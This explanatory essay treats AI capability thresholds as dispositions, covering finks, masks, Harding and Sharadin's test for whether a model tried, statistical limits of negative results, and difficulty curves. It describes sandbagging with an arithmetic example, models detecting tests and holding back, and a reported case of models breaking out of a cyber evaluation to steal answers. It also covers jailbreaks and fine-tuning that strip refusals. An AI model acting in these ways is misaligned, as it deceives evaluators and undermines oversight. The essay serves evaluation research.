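# How to define and test thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities as dispositions

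## What a capability threshold claims about an AI model

A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which an AI model's developer must apply stricter safeguards or assess the model further. Several large AI companies have published such thresholds since 2023. Most of these thresholds concern ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or speeding up AI research.

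Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical threshold. A model reaches the policy's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if "a well-resourced team could, using the model, accomplish" the complete design and deployment of a novel weapon, work that would otherwise require the team to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Notes to the policy narrow these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, the weapon could do damage on the scale of Covid-19 or worse, and "otherwise" can mean in a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

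This can be true of a model even if no such team exists and nobody has ever asked the model about a pathogen. The threshold concerns what would happen with the model compared with what would happen without it. Evaluators cannot run either case to the end, because that would mean producing a working weapon. A few thresholds depend instead on what has already happened. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one level for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates. Anyone with access to the company's records could check that, but only once the acceleration is under way, and most thresholds exist to give earlier warning.

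### What thresholds are for

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the underlying idea as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. This makes sense only for safeguards that are expensive or slow to prepare. A company can adopt a cheap precaution at the first suspicion of danger, but it may need years to prepare to protect a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it) from a determined thief, so it needs to know in advance when it must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

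Regulators and companies also use other kinds of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two of them, compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, above which it classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit the percentage points a model adds to the chance that criminals do a given amount of economic damage.

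The compute used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. It depends on much besides the model, including how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to do harm, and how well society has prepared. Capability is easier to estimate than risk and a better guide to danger than compute. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to proceed. They also complain that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and to neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

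### Dispositions

In philosophy, a disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do under given conditions. The standard example is fragility. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, even if it never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object actually does is necessary for it to have its dispositions.

A full description of a disposition includes its test conditions (philosophers often say "stimulus") and its manifestation, the behaviour that reveals it. Ordinary words for dispositions leave both vague. Striking is surely a test condition for fragility, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking is. Shattering is a manifestation, and perhaps the collapse of a house of cards is another. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) therefore separated the question of which conditions and which response a word like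 "fragile" stands for from the question of what it is for a thing to be disposed to respond in a given way to a given condition.

Companies that write thresholds have to solve the first of these problems. "Able to help with biological weapons" is as vague as "fragile". Google is more specific. It asks whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. That wording specifies the type of actor and situation, and a note specifies that the comparison is with a world without generative AI. How much harm counts as severe is still a matter of judgement.

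Dispositions also come in degrees. A champagne flute, for example, is more fragile than a jam jar. To account for this, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose proposal is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the fully specific ways someone might strike it. What counts as suitable depends partly on the context in which people are speaking. Similarly, a model that would guide one team in a hundred through a dangerous procedure and a model that would guide ninety both have the capability to some degree. Whoever sets the threshold must decide which degree matters.

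Finally, a disposition normally has a causal basis, a property of the thing that combines with the test conditions to produce the manifestation. The basis of a glass's fragility is its molecular structure. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that in an AI model the basis is the parameters and the architecture. People knew that glass was fragile long before they knew why, and the paper adds that evaluators can likewise measure a disposition without understanding how its basis works.

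### Finks and masks

The most natural definition of fragility is the simple conditional analysis:

*x is fragile if and only if x would break if struck.*

The "would" matters. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) recalls that Rudolf Carnap tried in the 1930s to define dispositions without it, using the plain logical conditional "if x is struck, x breaks". Logicians count that conditional as true whenever its first half is false, so an iron pot that nobody ever strikes counts as fragile. Similarly, if no novice has ever asked a model for help building a weapon, it is true that every novice who asked has failed to build one, but an AI developer would be mistaken to take comfort in that.

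The definition fails even with the "would". C. B. Martin published the best-known objection in 1994. In his example, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device called an electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that instant. The wire is dead, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. A reverse electro-fink makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. A fink is something that creates or removes a disposition at the moment its test conditions arise. Finks can be ordinary devices. Lewis points out that a fast and sensitive circuit breaker is a reverse electro-fink.

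Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird raised a different objection. A carefully packed glass will survive a blow, though it is as fragile as it was before. The packing is a mask, which means it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. In Bird's example, a person swallows poison with its antidote and is unharmed.

Lewis proposed a repair. Roughly, a thing is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone struck it *and it kept B for long enough*, the blow and B together would cause it to break. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings are like. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to cast a protective spell the moment anything hits it. That glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of the rest of the line, so it would be odd to call the others fragile but not this one.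 The repaired definition counts it as fragile, because the test is what would happen if the glass stayed as it is. A further clause requires B to be everything the thing itself contributes to the breaking, so a glass that would gain half of its weakness only when struck does not count as fragile beforehand.

The repair handles finks but not masks. A packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, accepts this diagnosis and proposes a further amendment. Lewis thought there might be no real dispute about masks, only two styles of "book-keeping". One can say that poison is disposed to kill and that antidotes mask the disposition, or that poison is disposed to kill when taken without an antidote. Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that such a list of exceptions would never end.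 For example, bubble wrap, a vat of honey or a very slow hammer could each keep a vase from breaking.

People testing an AI model don't have to settle this argument, but they do have to say which style they are using. A content filter, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones, is closely analogous to the packing around the glass. A refusal is a looser analogue, since developers train it into the same weights that hold the dangerous knowledge, but it too can hide a capability and leave it intact. Google warns that anyone who can modify a model's weights may be able to remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model" and so gain access to the capabilities they blocked. It therefore defines its critical levels by the danger that a model would pose "absent mitigation measures", which is like describing the poison without the antidote. A developer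 who reports only that its product declined every dangerous request has described the model with its safeguards in place, like the glass in its packing.

The AI counterpart of a fink is a model that changes when someone tests it. For example, an online service might recognise a known evaluator's traffic and switch to a smaller model during the test, so the evaluator would measure a system that no customer uses. Or an agent with a lasting memory might learn the skill that the examiners were looking for from the test itself. A model that recognises a test and holds back is slightly different. Its weights stay the same, so the basis of the capability is still there, and the capability is better described as masked. The practical problem is similar, and Anthropic says it can make no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

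Tests can also err in the other direction, when something other than the disposition produces the manifestation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test solutions. The break-in was fairly good evidence that the models could break into computer systems, but a high score obtained with stolen answers is no evidence that a model can solve the test problems.

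### Second-order dispositions

An object can also have a second-order disposition, which is a disposition to gain another disposition. Glass-blowers heat a new joint and cool it slowly to make it less fragile, which works because the joint is disposed to become tougher under that treatment. Friend and Kimpton-Nye report Alan Hájek's argument that Martin's wire has a second-order disposition too, because the electro-fink can make the wire live only if the wire is disposed to become live.

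The claim that a model "could be fine-tuned to do X" describes a disposition to gain a capability. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, which changes its weights. The test condition is this further training, and the manifestation is that the model gains the capability to do X. Prompting can't test the claim because it doesn't change the weights.

To be useful, a claim that a particular model could be fine-tuned into a dangerous one has to name a budget, a body of training data and a level of skill. Without those limits, the claim is true of almost any model, because engineers with enough data and computing power could train a large network to do a great many things even from random starting weights. A short training run may add a skill, or it may only remove a refusal and expose a skill the model already had. The two cases look the same from outside, since either way the model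 did not help before the run and does afterwards. But if the run only removed a refusal, the original weights already had the capability, and an attacker would not need to supply any expertise through the training data.

### Capability, performance and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, but evaluators observe its performance, which is what it did on a certain set of tasks on a certain day. Voudouris and colleagues treat performance as the manifestation of a capability in a narrow range of contexts, and they criticise the habit of reading a benchmark score as the capability itself. A single score does not show why a model failed where it did, or how it would do on harder problems.

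A success is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. A model that completes a difficult task without cheating can do that task, at least sometimes. But a model may fail a task it can do because it refused, the prompt was badly worded, it lacked a tool, or it had too little time. Evaluators therefore put work into elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and often state their conclusions in negative form. When OpenAI announced a possible shift in its models' hacking abilities in 2026, it said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

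A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the opportunity or incentive. Voudouris and colleagues treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions and distinguish them by what makes the behaviour more or less likely. They would measure a capability by how behaviour changes as a task becomes more demanding and a propensity by how it changes with the incentives, recording each as a curve rather than a score. Other writers make the distinction by defining a capability as what a model does when it tries.

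The distinction between ability and propensity determines what a developer has to prove. For the danger that an AI system might sabotage the company that runs it, Anthropic accepts evidence either that models lack the ability to do it unnoticed or that they lack the propensity to deceive. While models are weak, the argument from inability is simple and hard to fault. Once they are strong enough to succeed, the developer has to rely on monitoring, restrictions and the models' propensities. Weapons are different because a human user supplies the intention. The main propensity that still matters there is the model's tendency to refuse, which hides the capability without removing it.

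### Which system has the capability

An AI capability could be attributed to the bare weights, to the model in a scaffold, or to the product that customers use. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The product includes filters, account checks and monitoring.

In an example from Lewis, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to bother because his very big brother will hurt anyone who does. Lewis attributes this disposition to the brother rather than to Willie, because its causal basis is in the brother. Similarly, if a model writes an exploit only when a scaffold runs its code, returns the error messages and lets it try forty times, it would be misleading to credit the weights alone with the capability.

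They do contribute, though, and more than Willie does. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) observes that a capability can belong to a group. For example, if one soldier can use targeting equipment and another can operate missiles, together they can engage an aircraft. The paper also gives a test for whether a thing has gained a disposition of its own, which is whether the thing itself had to change. When somebody publishes a better scaffold for a model, the weights don't change, so by this test they gain no disposition. They were already disposed to do the task inside a scaffold like that one, even though none existed. The new capability belongs to the combined system, which is also new.

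Google accounts for this by adding scaffolds and extra computing time in its tests, so as to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. Anthropic's weapons threshold also covers the people using the model, because it concerns whether a team with the model could accomplish the design and deployment, and the answer may depend on the team. Someone who steals the weights does not get the product's filter, so even a thorough test of the finished product cannot show what the thief would have.

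### What can change after a test

The context of use can change while the system stays the same. New users bring different expertise, other languages, longer sessions and purposes that the evaluators did not think of. This gives the model no new disposition, but it exposes the model to conditions that the test did not sample. CSIS notes that measured performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and user skill, so a result from one set of conditions may be a weak guide to performance in others.

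The surrounding software changes more often. A company may give its model a web browser, let it reason for longer, or loosen a filter that was stopping too many harmless requests. The first two changes make the system more capable without changing the weights. Loosening the filter removes part of a mask, which can expose capabilities the system already had.

A change to the weights is the most fundamental kind, because it alters the causal basis itself. Developers release updated versions of a model under the same name, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune it. A test of the earlier version is then evidence about a similar but different model, and how similar depends on the training. Google does not repeat its full assessment for every new version. It first checks whether the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and then whether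 the increase could undermine its reasons for thinking the model acceptable.

Finally, a model can cross a threshold in either direction without being modified, because the people and defences around it change. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where banks would invest in detection after the first incidents, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and so reduce the potential for damage. An attacker who hires a microbiologist increases it. The effect of such changes depends on how a company words its threshold. Anthropic compares a model with the AI models of 2023, so the model does not drop below the threshold merely because its competitors have caught up. If a threshold refers to expected harm, as Google's does for biological weapons, new vaccine stockpiles or terrorist groups can move a model across it.

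An evaluation tests one version of a system, in one set of conditions, on one occasion. Karnofsky grants that even a model that passed the hardest practicable tests might lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled environment differs from the real world. A model that failed them might have the capability without showing it, or might gain it with one more training run. Companies still use such evaluations to decide whether to release a model to millions of people and how long to wait before testing it again, so it matters what a single evaluation can establish about what a model would do.

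## Defining a capability by what a model does when it tries

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition of capability that allows for this. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". They use "tried" in a minimal sense and do not claim that models have a will. Much of their paper is about what trying could mean for a program that turns text into more text, and how an evaluator could tell whether an output was an attempt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites their definition in explaining what capability evaluations look for.

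### What counts as the model

A claim about a capability must specify what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, which together determine a mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the rule that picks a token from the scores, the wording of the prompt, any tools and any content filter. They compare these conditions to how good the light is when a man called Kevin tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and whether he may pick a vase up.

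They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a general rule, they count a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed across every test, so an elaborate scaffold that chains many model calls may amount to a new model. Voudouris and colleagues cite them and also demand a clearly defined subject, complaining that a benchmark score often mixes the properties of the bare model with those of its system prompt, filters, tools and even users.

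The evaluator also has to define the task by choosing a set of queries and a success condition for each. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, the queries are pairs of numbers and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. Queries and success conditions are much harder to choose for a task like helping to make a weapon, and a poor choice undermines the evaluation. If Kevin is tested on forged Yuan vases, his results are evidence about his ability to spot Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

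### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin argue that any definition of capability has to meet three requirements, the simplest of which is reliability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It might output a correct proof or working malware by chance, but nobody would call it capable of either. A capability therefore requires success over a range of queries, and how much success is enough depends on the task. They note that for a harmful task like producing hate speech, an evaluator might be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

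A definition must also separate competence from performance. Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries even if he misses one in bad light. Harding and Sharadin treat a poor prompt like bad light, so a model can fail because of one and still have the capability.

The remaining requirement is non-coincidence. Kevin could lack the ability and still sort every vase correctly, because he has memorised the answers or because the forgeries in this batch happen to be in worse condition. Both things have happened with language models. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using simple tricks, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they wrote to make the tricks give the wrong answer. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a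 dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most people who build and test models work with what they call the orthodox analysis:

*A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries for that task.*

This definition accounts for reliability. It also separates competence from performance, because failure with one prompt doesn't disprove the capability. But it doesn't rule out coincidence, since Kevin could satisfy it from memory alone.

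### Testing whether a model tried

Their own definition, which they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds an "if":

*A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was an attempt at the task, the model succeeds.*

To find out whether an output was an attempt at the task, the evaluator changes the input. If the model is attempting the task, its output should change when the query changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model asked only for 23 + 34 answers 57. It also answers 57 if the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, and it may happen to answer 57 if told to output a random number between 50 and 60.

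| Prompt | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | The answer changes to 58 | The answer stays 57 | Adding |
| The sum, with an instruction to output 57 | The answer stays 57 | The answer stays 57 | Repeating a number |
| The sum, with an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | The answer probably changes | The answer probably changes | Picking at random |

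Only the first row counts as evidence about addition. An output can pass the test and still be wrong, because a model can fail even when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits of the test. It cannot separate two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator may have no irrelevant change to make. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to rule out the model answering from memory. They suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings.

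Another problem is sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability in an evaluation. A model could add two numbers correctly and then report one more than the sum, answering 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the question is reworded, so it passes both halves of the test while getting every answer wrong. The evaluator might then record an honest attempt by a model that can't add. In arithmetic, anyone would soon notice the pattern and realize that the model can add, but a deliberate mistake in a long piece of code would be much harder to tell from an honest one.

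### The protocol on a dangerous task

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into an evaluation protocol:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Apply a test for trying, registered in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
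5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeded on the queries it tried. If there is no such set of conditions, conclude that it lacks the capability.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Each query could be a flawed program, and the model succeeds if its exploit works on an isolated test machine. To check whether the model is trying, the evaluators alter the flaw so that the old exploit would no longer work, and separately reword the request without touching the program. If the model is analysing the code, its exploit should change with the flaw but stay essentially the same when only the wording changes. A refusal doesn't change with the flaw, so the evaluators discard it instead of counting it as a failure, which would make a cautious model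 look incapable.

A memorised exploit may also stay the same when the flaw changes, in which case the evaluators would discard it. Discarding it is right for a claim about general skill but may be wrong for a claim about danger, since a memorised exploit can break into a computer as well as an original one. Harding and Sharadin allow for such cases with the idea of a deployment-specific ability. Kevin, who lacks the general ability, could still work for an auctioneer who handled only vases he had memorised. Conversely, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability but lacks the deployment-specific one. Whoever sets a threshold has to say which of these abilities it covers.

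Discarding outputs also leaves evaluators with less evidence. If the model refuses 240 of 300 requests, they have 60 attempts to judge, and stricter refusal training might leave them with a dozen. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a very narrow range of attempts. If a model refuses every request, their definition, read as a plain logical conditional, implies that the model has the capability, because no attempt failed. Carnap's definition of fragility had the same fault, since it counted an iron pot as fragile if nobody struck it. To avoid this, evaluators have to require a minimum number of real attempts.

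Evaluators can get a model to attempt a task more often by changing background conditions such as the prompt. Putting worked examples before the question can show the model which task to attempt, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal training, mainly affect whether it tries. In 2023 Zou and colleagues scored jailbreaks by how often the model made a "reasonable attempt" at a harmful request, and Harding and Sharadin point out that this measure makes sense only with some account of what an attempt is. If no permissible test produces an attempt, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails catastrophically.

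Knowing everything a model can do would still not settle every threshold, because some thresholds concern what people can do with the model. Harding and Sharadin treat "the model can create malware" and "inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model" as separate claims, since either could be true without the other, and their paper analyses only claims about models. Anthropic's weapons threshold is about what a team could do using a model, so the protocol can supply only part of the evidence on whether a model meets it.

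### What zero successes show

Under this definition, evaluators need only one suitable set of background conditions to establish a capability, but no finite search can establish that a model lacks it. They can stop once they find a prompt with which the model reliably writes working exploits, but after fifty failed prompts, the fifty-first might still work. The protocol's last step lets evaluators conclude that a model lacks the capability if no suitable set of conditions exists, but they will have tried only several. In practice, a negative result is a claim about the conditions they sampled, and its strength depends on the number of attempts.

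If the chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
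|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

If all 300 outputs in the exploit example had been real attempts, zero successes would have put the upper bound on the model's success rate at about 1%. Discarding the 240 refusals leaves 60 attempts and raises the bound to about 5%. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all 60 more often than not.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the task. An attacker who can check exploits automatically might run the model a hundred times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one working exploit. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, and would not have time for a hundred tries.

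The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs on one query tend to succeed or fail together. If the 60 attempts were ten runs on each of six queries, and all ten runs on a query always had the same outcome, there would be only six independent results and the upper bound would be 39%. The bound also applies only to the mix of queries and conditions that the evaluators sampled. If somebody later publishes a better jailbreak, even thousands more attempts with the old prompts would not show how well it works.

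A positive finding can also mislead, because evaluators who try many prompts may find one that scores well by luck. A model that guesses at ten questions with four options each has about a 2% chance of getting six or more right. If it guesses afresh with each of a hundred prompts, the chance that at least one prompt yields six or more is about 86%. Evaluators can check for this by testing the best-scoring prompt on new questions. Luck is less of a concern with exploits, since a random program is almost never a working exploit.

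Educational testing has a statistical model that allows for both misleading failures and lucky successes. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, includes it among several alternatives. The model represents capability as a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, takes both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. One without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. *Position* cautions that such models describe human test-takers and need adapting for AI. For example, if an AI model refuses nearly every dangerous question, *s* is close to 1 on those questions, so a long run of failures is hardly any evidence that it lacks the skill.

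### A fine-tuned model as a different model

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so they hold that fine-tuning produces a second model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from its weights. They still count a test of the fine-tuned model as indirect evidence about the original. If a model can do a task after fine-tuning that uses very little computing power compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already, though even a short run might teach it something new. They suggest limited fine-tuning as a practical alternative to searching through prompts, and the computing power it takes as a possible measure of how hard a capability is to elicit.

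Harding and Sharadin also discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Developers use this method to discourage harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that the method usually leaves a model's capabilities intact and changes how often the model tries to use them. It updates the parameters far less than earlier training did, and the usual versions penalise large shifts in the model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes its effects, and jailbreaks bypass them.

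Because a fine-tuned copy counts as a different model, a company could truthfully say that the model it tested lacks a capability, even if fine-tuning gives a copy that capability within a day. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights also needs to know about the original's second-order dispositions, meaning the capabilities it would gain if fine-tuned.

Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own definition. If training ensured that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, it would be natural to say that the training had removed the model's ability to produce it. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it would still have the ability under their definition.

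### Objections to conditional definitions of ability

Philosophers know this difficulty from a long debate about human abilities. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense relevant to free will, when they would do it if they chose to. Later writers replaced choosing with trying and applied the idea to abilities in general. J. L. Austin objected that a skilled golfer may try to hole an easy putt and miss, yet one might still say that he could have holed it. Harding and Sharadin avoid this objection by requiring only that success be reliable.

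Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. It concerns a man, Larry, who is so averse to red sweets that he can't even try to take one from a bowl. The conditional "if he tried, he would succeed" is true of him, but he can't take a red sweet. A model with perfect refusal training is much like Larry, because it can't try to do a dangerous task even if it would succeed by trying.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, respond by requiring that an action be practically available. On their account, a person can do something if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. An action is typically available if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this amendment, and suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is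 likely to output text that carries it out. A model with no chance of producing hate speech would then lack the ability to produce it. Ordinary refusal training is imperfect, so the action would remain available to some degree, which evaluators could estimate by sampling the model's outputs.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the added requirement does not solve the problem. Larry might not know about his phobia, so he could reasonably decide to take a red sweet and then find that he was unable to try. Kittle adds that trying, as these accounts understand it, is acting, under a description that leaves open whether the act succeeds. Asking whether Larry is able to try therefore repeats the original question. If the extra requirement fails to capture what it is to be able to try, there will be more counterexamples like Larry, but if it succeeds,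 it is already a full account of ability and the conditional is unnecessary.

This objection is strong against the conditional as an explanation of what ability is, but weaker against the protocol. Harding and Sharadin test for trying by seeing how outputs respond to changes in the input, and an evaluator can do that without first knowing what the model is able to do. The problem remains only for a model that never tries, and the protocol has no data on such a model anyway. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, draw a related distinction between a theory of when sentences about ability are true, which they accept may take some abilities for granted, and an explanation of ability itself, which they say may not. They expect that no conditional approach will succeed. Other philosophers have tried defining an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but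 Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

Kittle also rejects the idea that general abilities always concern normal conditions. In one example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music, so there are no normal conditions for memorising cards in which both could do it. In another, an army officer who asks whether a bridge will hold soldiers marching in step is asking about abnormal conditions. Kittle concludes that the relevant conditions depend partly on what the speaker has in mind. For a capability threshold, the speaker is the company or regulator that wrote it, and evaluators have to guess the conditions unless the threshold names them. To compare models, Harding and Sharadin recommend testing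 each under the conditions in which it does best, provided it is really attempting the task.

A further objection is that things that cannot try can still have capabilities. Kittle gives the example of an asteroid, which can cause a mass extinction. Harding and Sharadin use a minimal definition of trying, which they can apply to a language model without deciding whether it is an agent, but the difference between objects and agents may affect how long a test result remains valid.

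### Objects, habits and skills

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, contrast the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, with the abilities of agents. A glass doesn't have to do anything to be fragile, whereas people and animals acquire abilities by practising and adjusting to feedback. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes the ability to play the piano or speak French as available even when dormant, but Kasirzadeh and McGeer stress that such abilities get rusty with disuse. They also distinguish habits, which are fairly fixed routines like tying shoelaces, from skills like mountaineering, which a person keeps adapting to new circumstances.

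Kasirzadeh and McGeer group older AI programs that follow hand-written rules with the glass. If an opponent repeatedly beats such a chess program with the same strategy, the program does not develop a counter-strategy. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, acquire their abilities through something more like practice. Unlike human abilities, these remain fairly stable without further practice, and an engineer can transfer them all at once by copying the system. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call them "blended" abilities.

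Developers usually keep a large language model's weights fixed while people use it. As long as the weights stay fixed, disuse doesn't make an old test result outdated, as it might for a pianist's exam result. If a system keeps learning from its users, its capability is more like a skill, and a test describes only the stage it had reached at the time.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the disposition is to appear in suitable conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of suitable conditions is. A dog that always sits when its owner tells it to, but ignores everybody else, has a strong disposition to sit that is not very robust. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a capability to be strong under some set of conditions, but it need not be robust at all. A model that writes working exploits only after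 one peculiar prompt therefore has the capability as much as one that writes them for anyone who asks. This is reasonable if the worry is a thief with unlimited time to search for the prompt. But a company estimating how many of its customers could misuse a model also needs to know how robust the capability is, which a verdict of "able" or "not able" leaves out.

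## Measuring a capability as a curve of success against difficulty

A verdict of "able" or "not able" also leaves out how hard a task the model can manage. Instead of a score, Voudouris and colleagues recommend a curve that plots the chance of success against the difficulty of the task. A company could then define its threshold as a particular chance of success at a particular difficulty, and check whether the model's curve passes above that point.

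### The formula

The quantity they want to measure is

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

or in words, the probability of *v* given *π* and *θ*. The letter *v* stands for the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer or a working exploit. *π* (here only a label, not the number 3.14) stands for the features of the situation that affect whether the behaviour occurs, and *θ* for the properties of the system that affect it. With a wine glass, *v* is breaking, *π* is the force of the blow and *θ* is what the glass is made of. Nobody can read *θ* off an AI model directly. Evaluators keep the system the same, change *π* and record how often *v* happens.

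The distinction between capabilities and propensities corresponds to a distinction between two kinds of feature in *π*. Some features are demands, which make the behaviour harder to carry out. For a cyberattack, these might include the number of flaws the attacker has to chain together and the specialist knowledge each one requires. Other features are incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or whether someone seems to be monitoring the conversation. Voudouris and colleagues call the two kinds conceptually independent and allow that there may be others, such as the tools or time available.

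In an actual test, a task's demands and the model's incentives both affect the success rate. If a model refuses 80% of requests of a certain kind, however easy they are, its success rate can't rise above 20% even on trivial tasks. A model that merely lacked skill would do well on the easiest tasks, so a curve that starts at 20% and falls as difficulty increases is a sign of refusals. An average over all the tasks could be low in either case, so it wouldn't distinguish refusals from a lack of skill.

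### Four steps

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the procedure with arithmetic. Evaluators first define the system they are measuring. Voudouris and colleagues think every evaluation should cover the system users get, and that safety evaluations may also need to examine the bare model closely.

Next, evaluators form a hypothesis about what makes the task hard. For arithmetic, it might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. They measure these features for every problem before the model attempts any, so that they don't call a problem difficult just because the model failed it. Finally, they test the model several times on each of many problems across the whole range and estimate its chance of success at each combination of features. Success might hold steady up to a certain number of steps and then drop sharply, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer.

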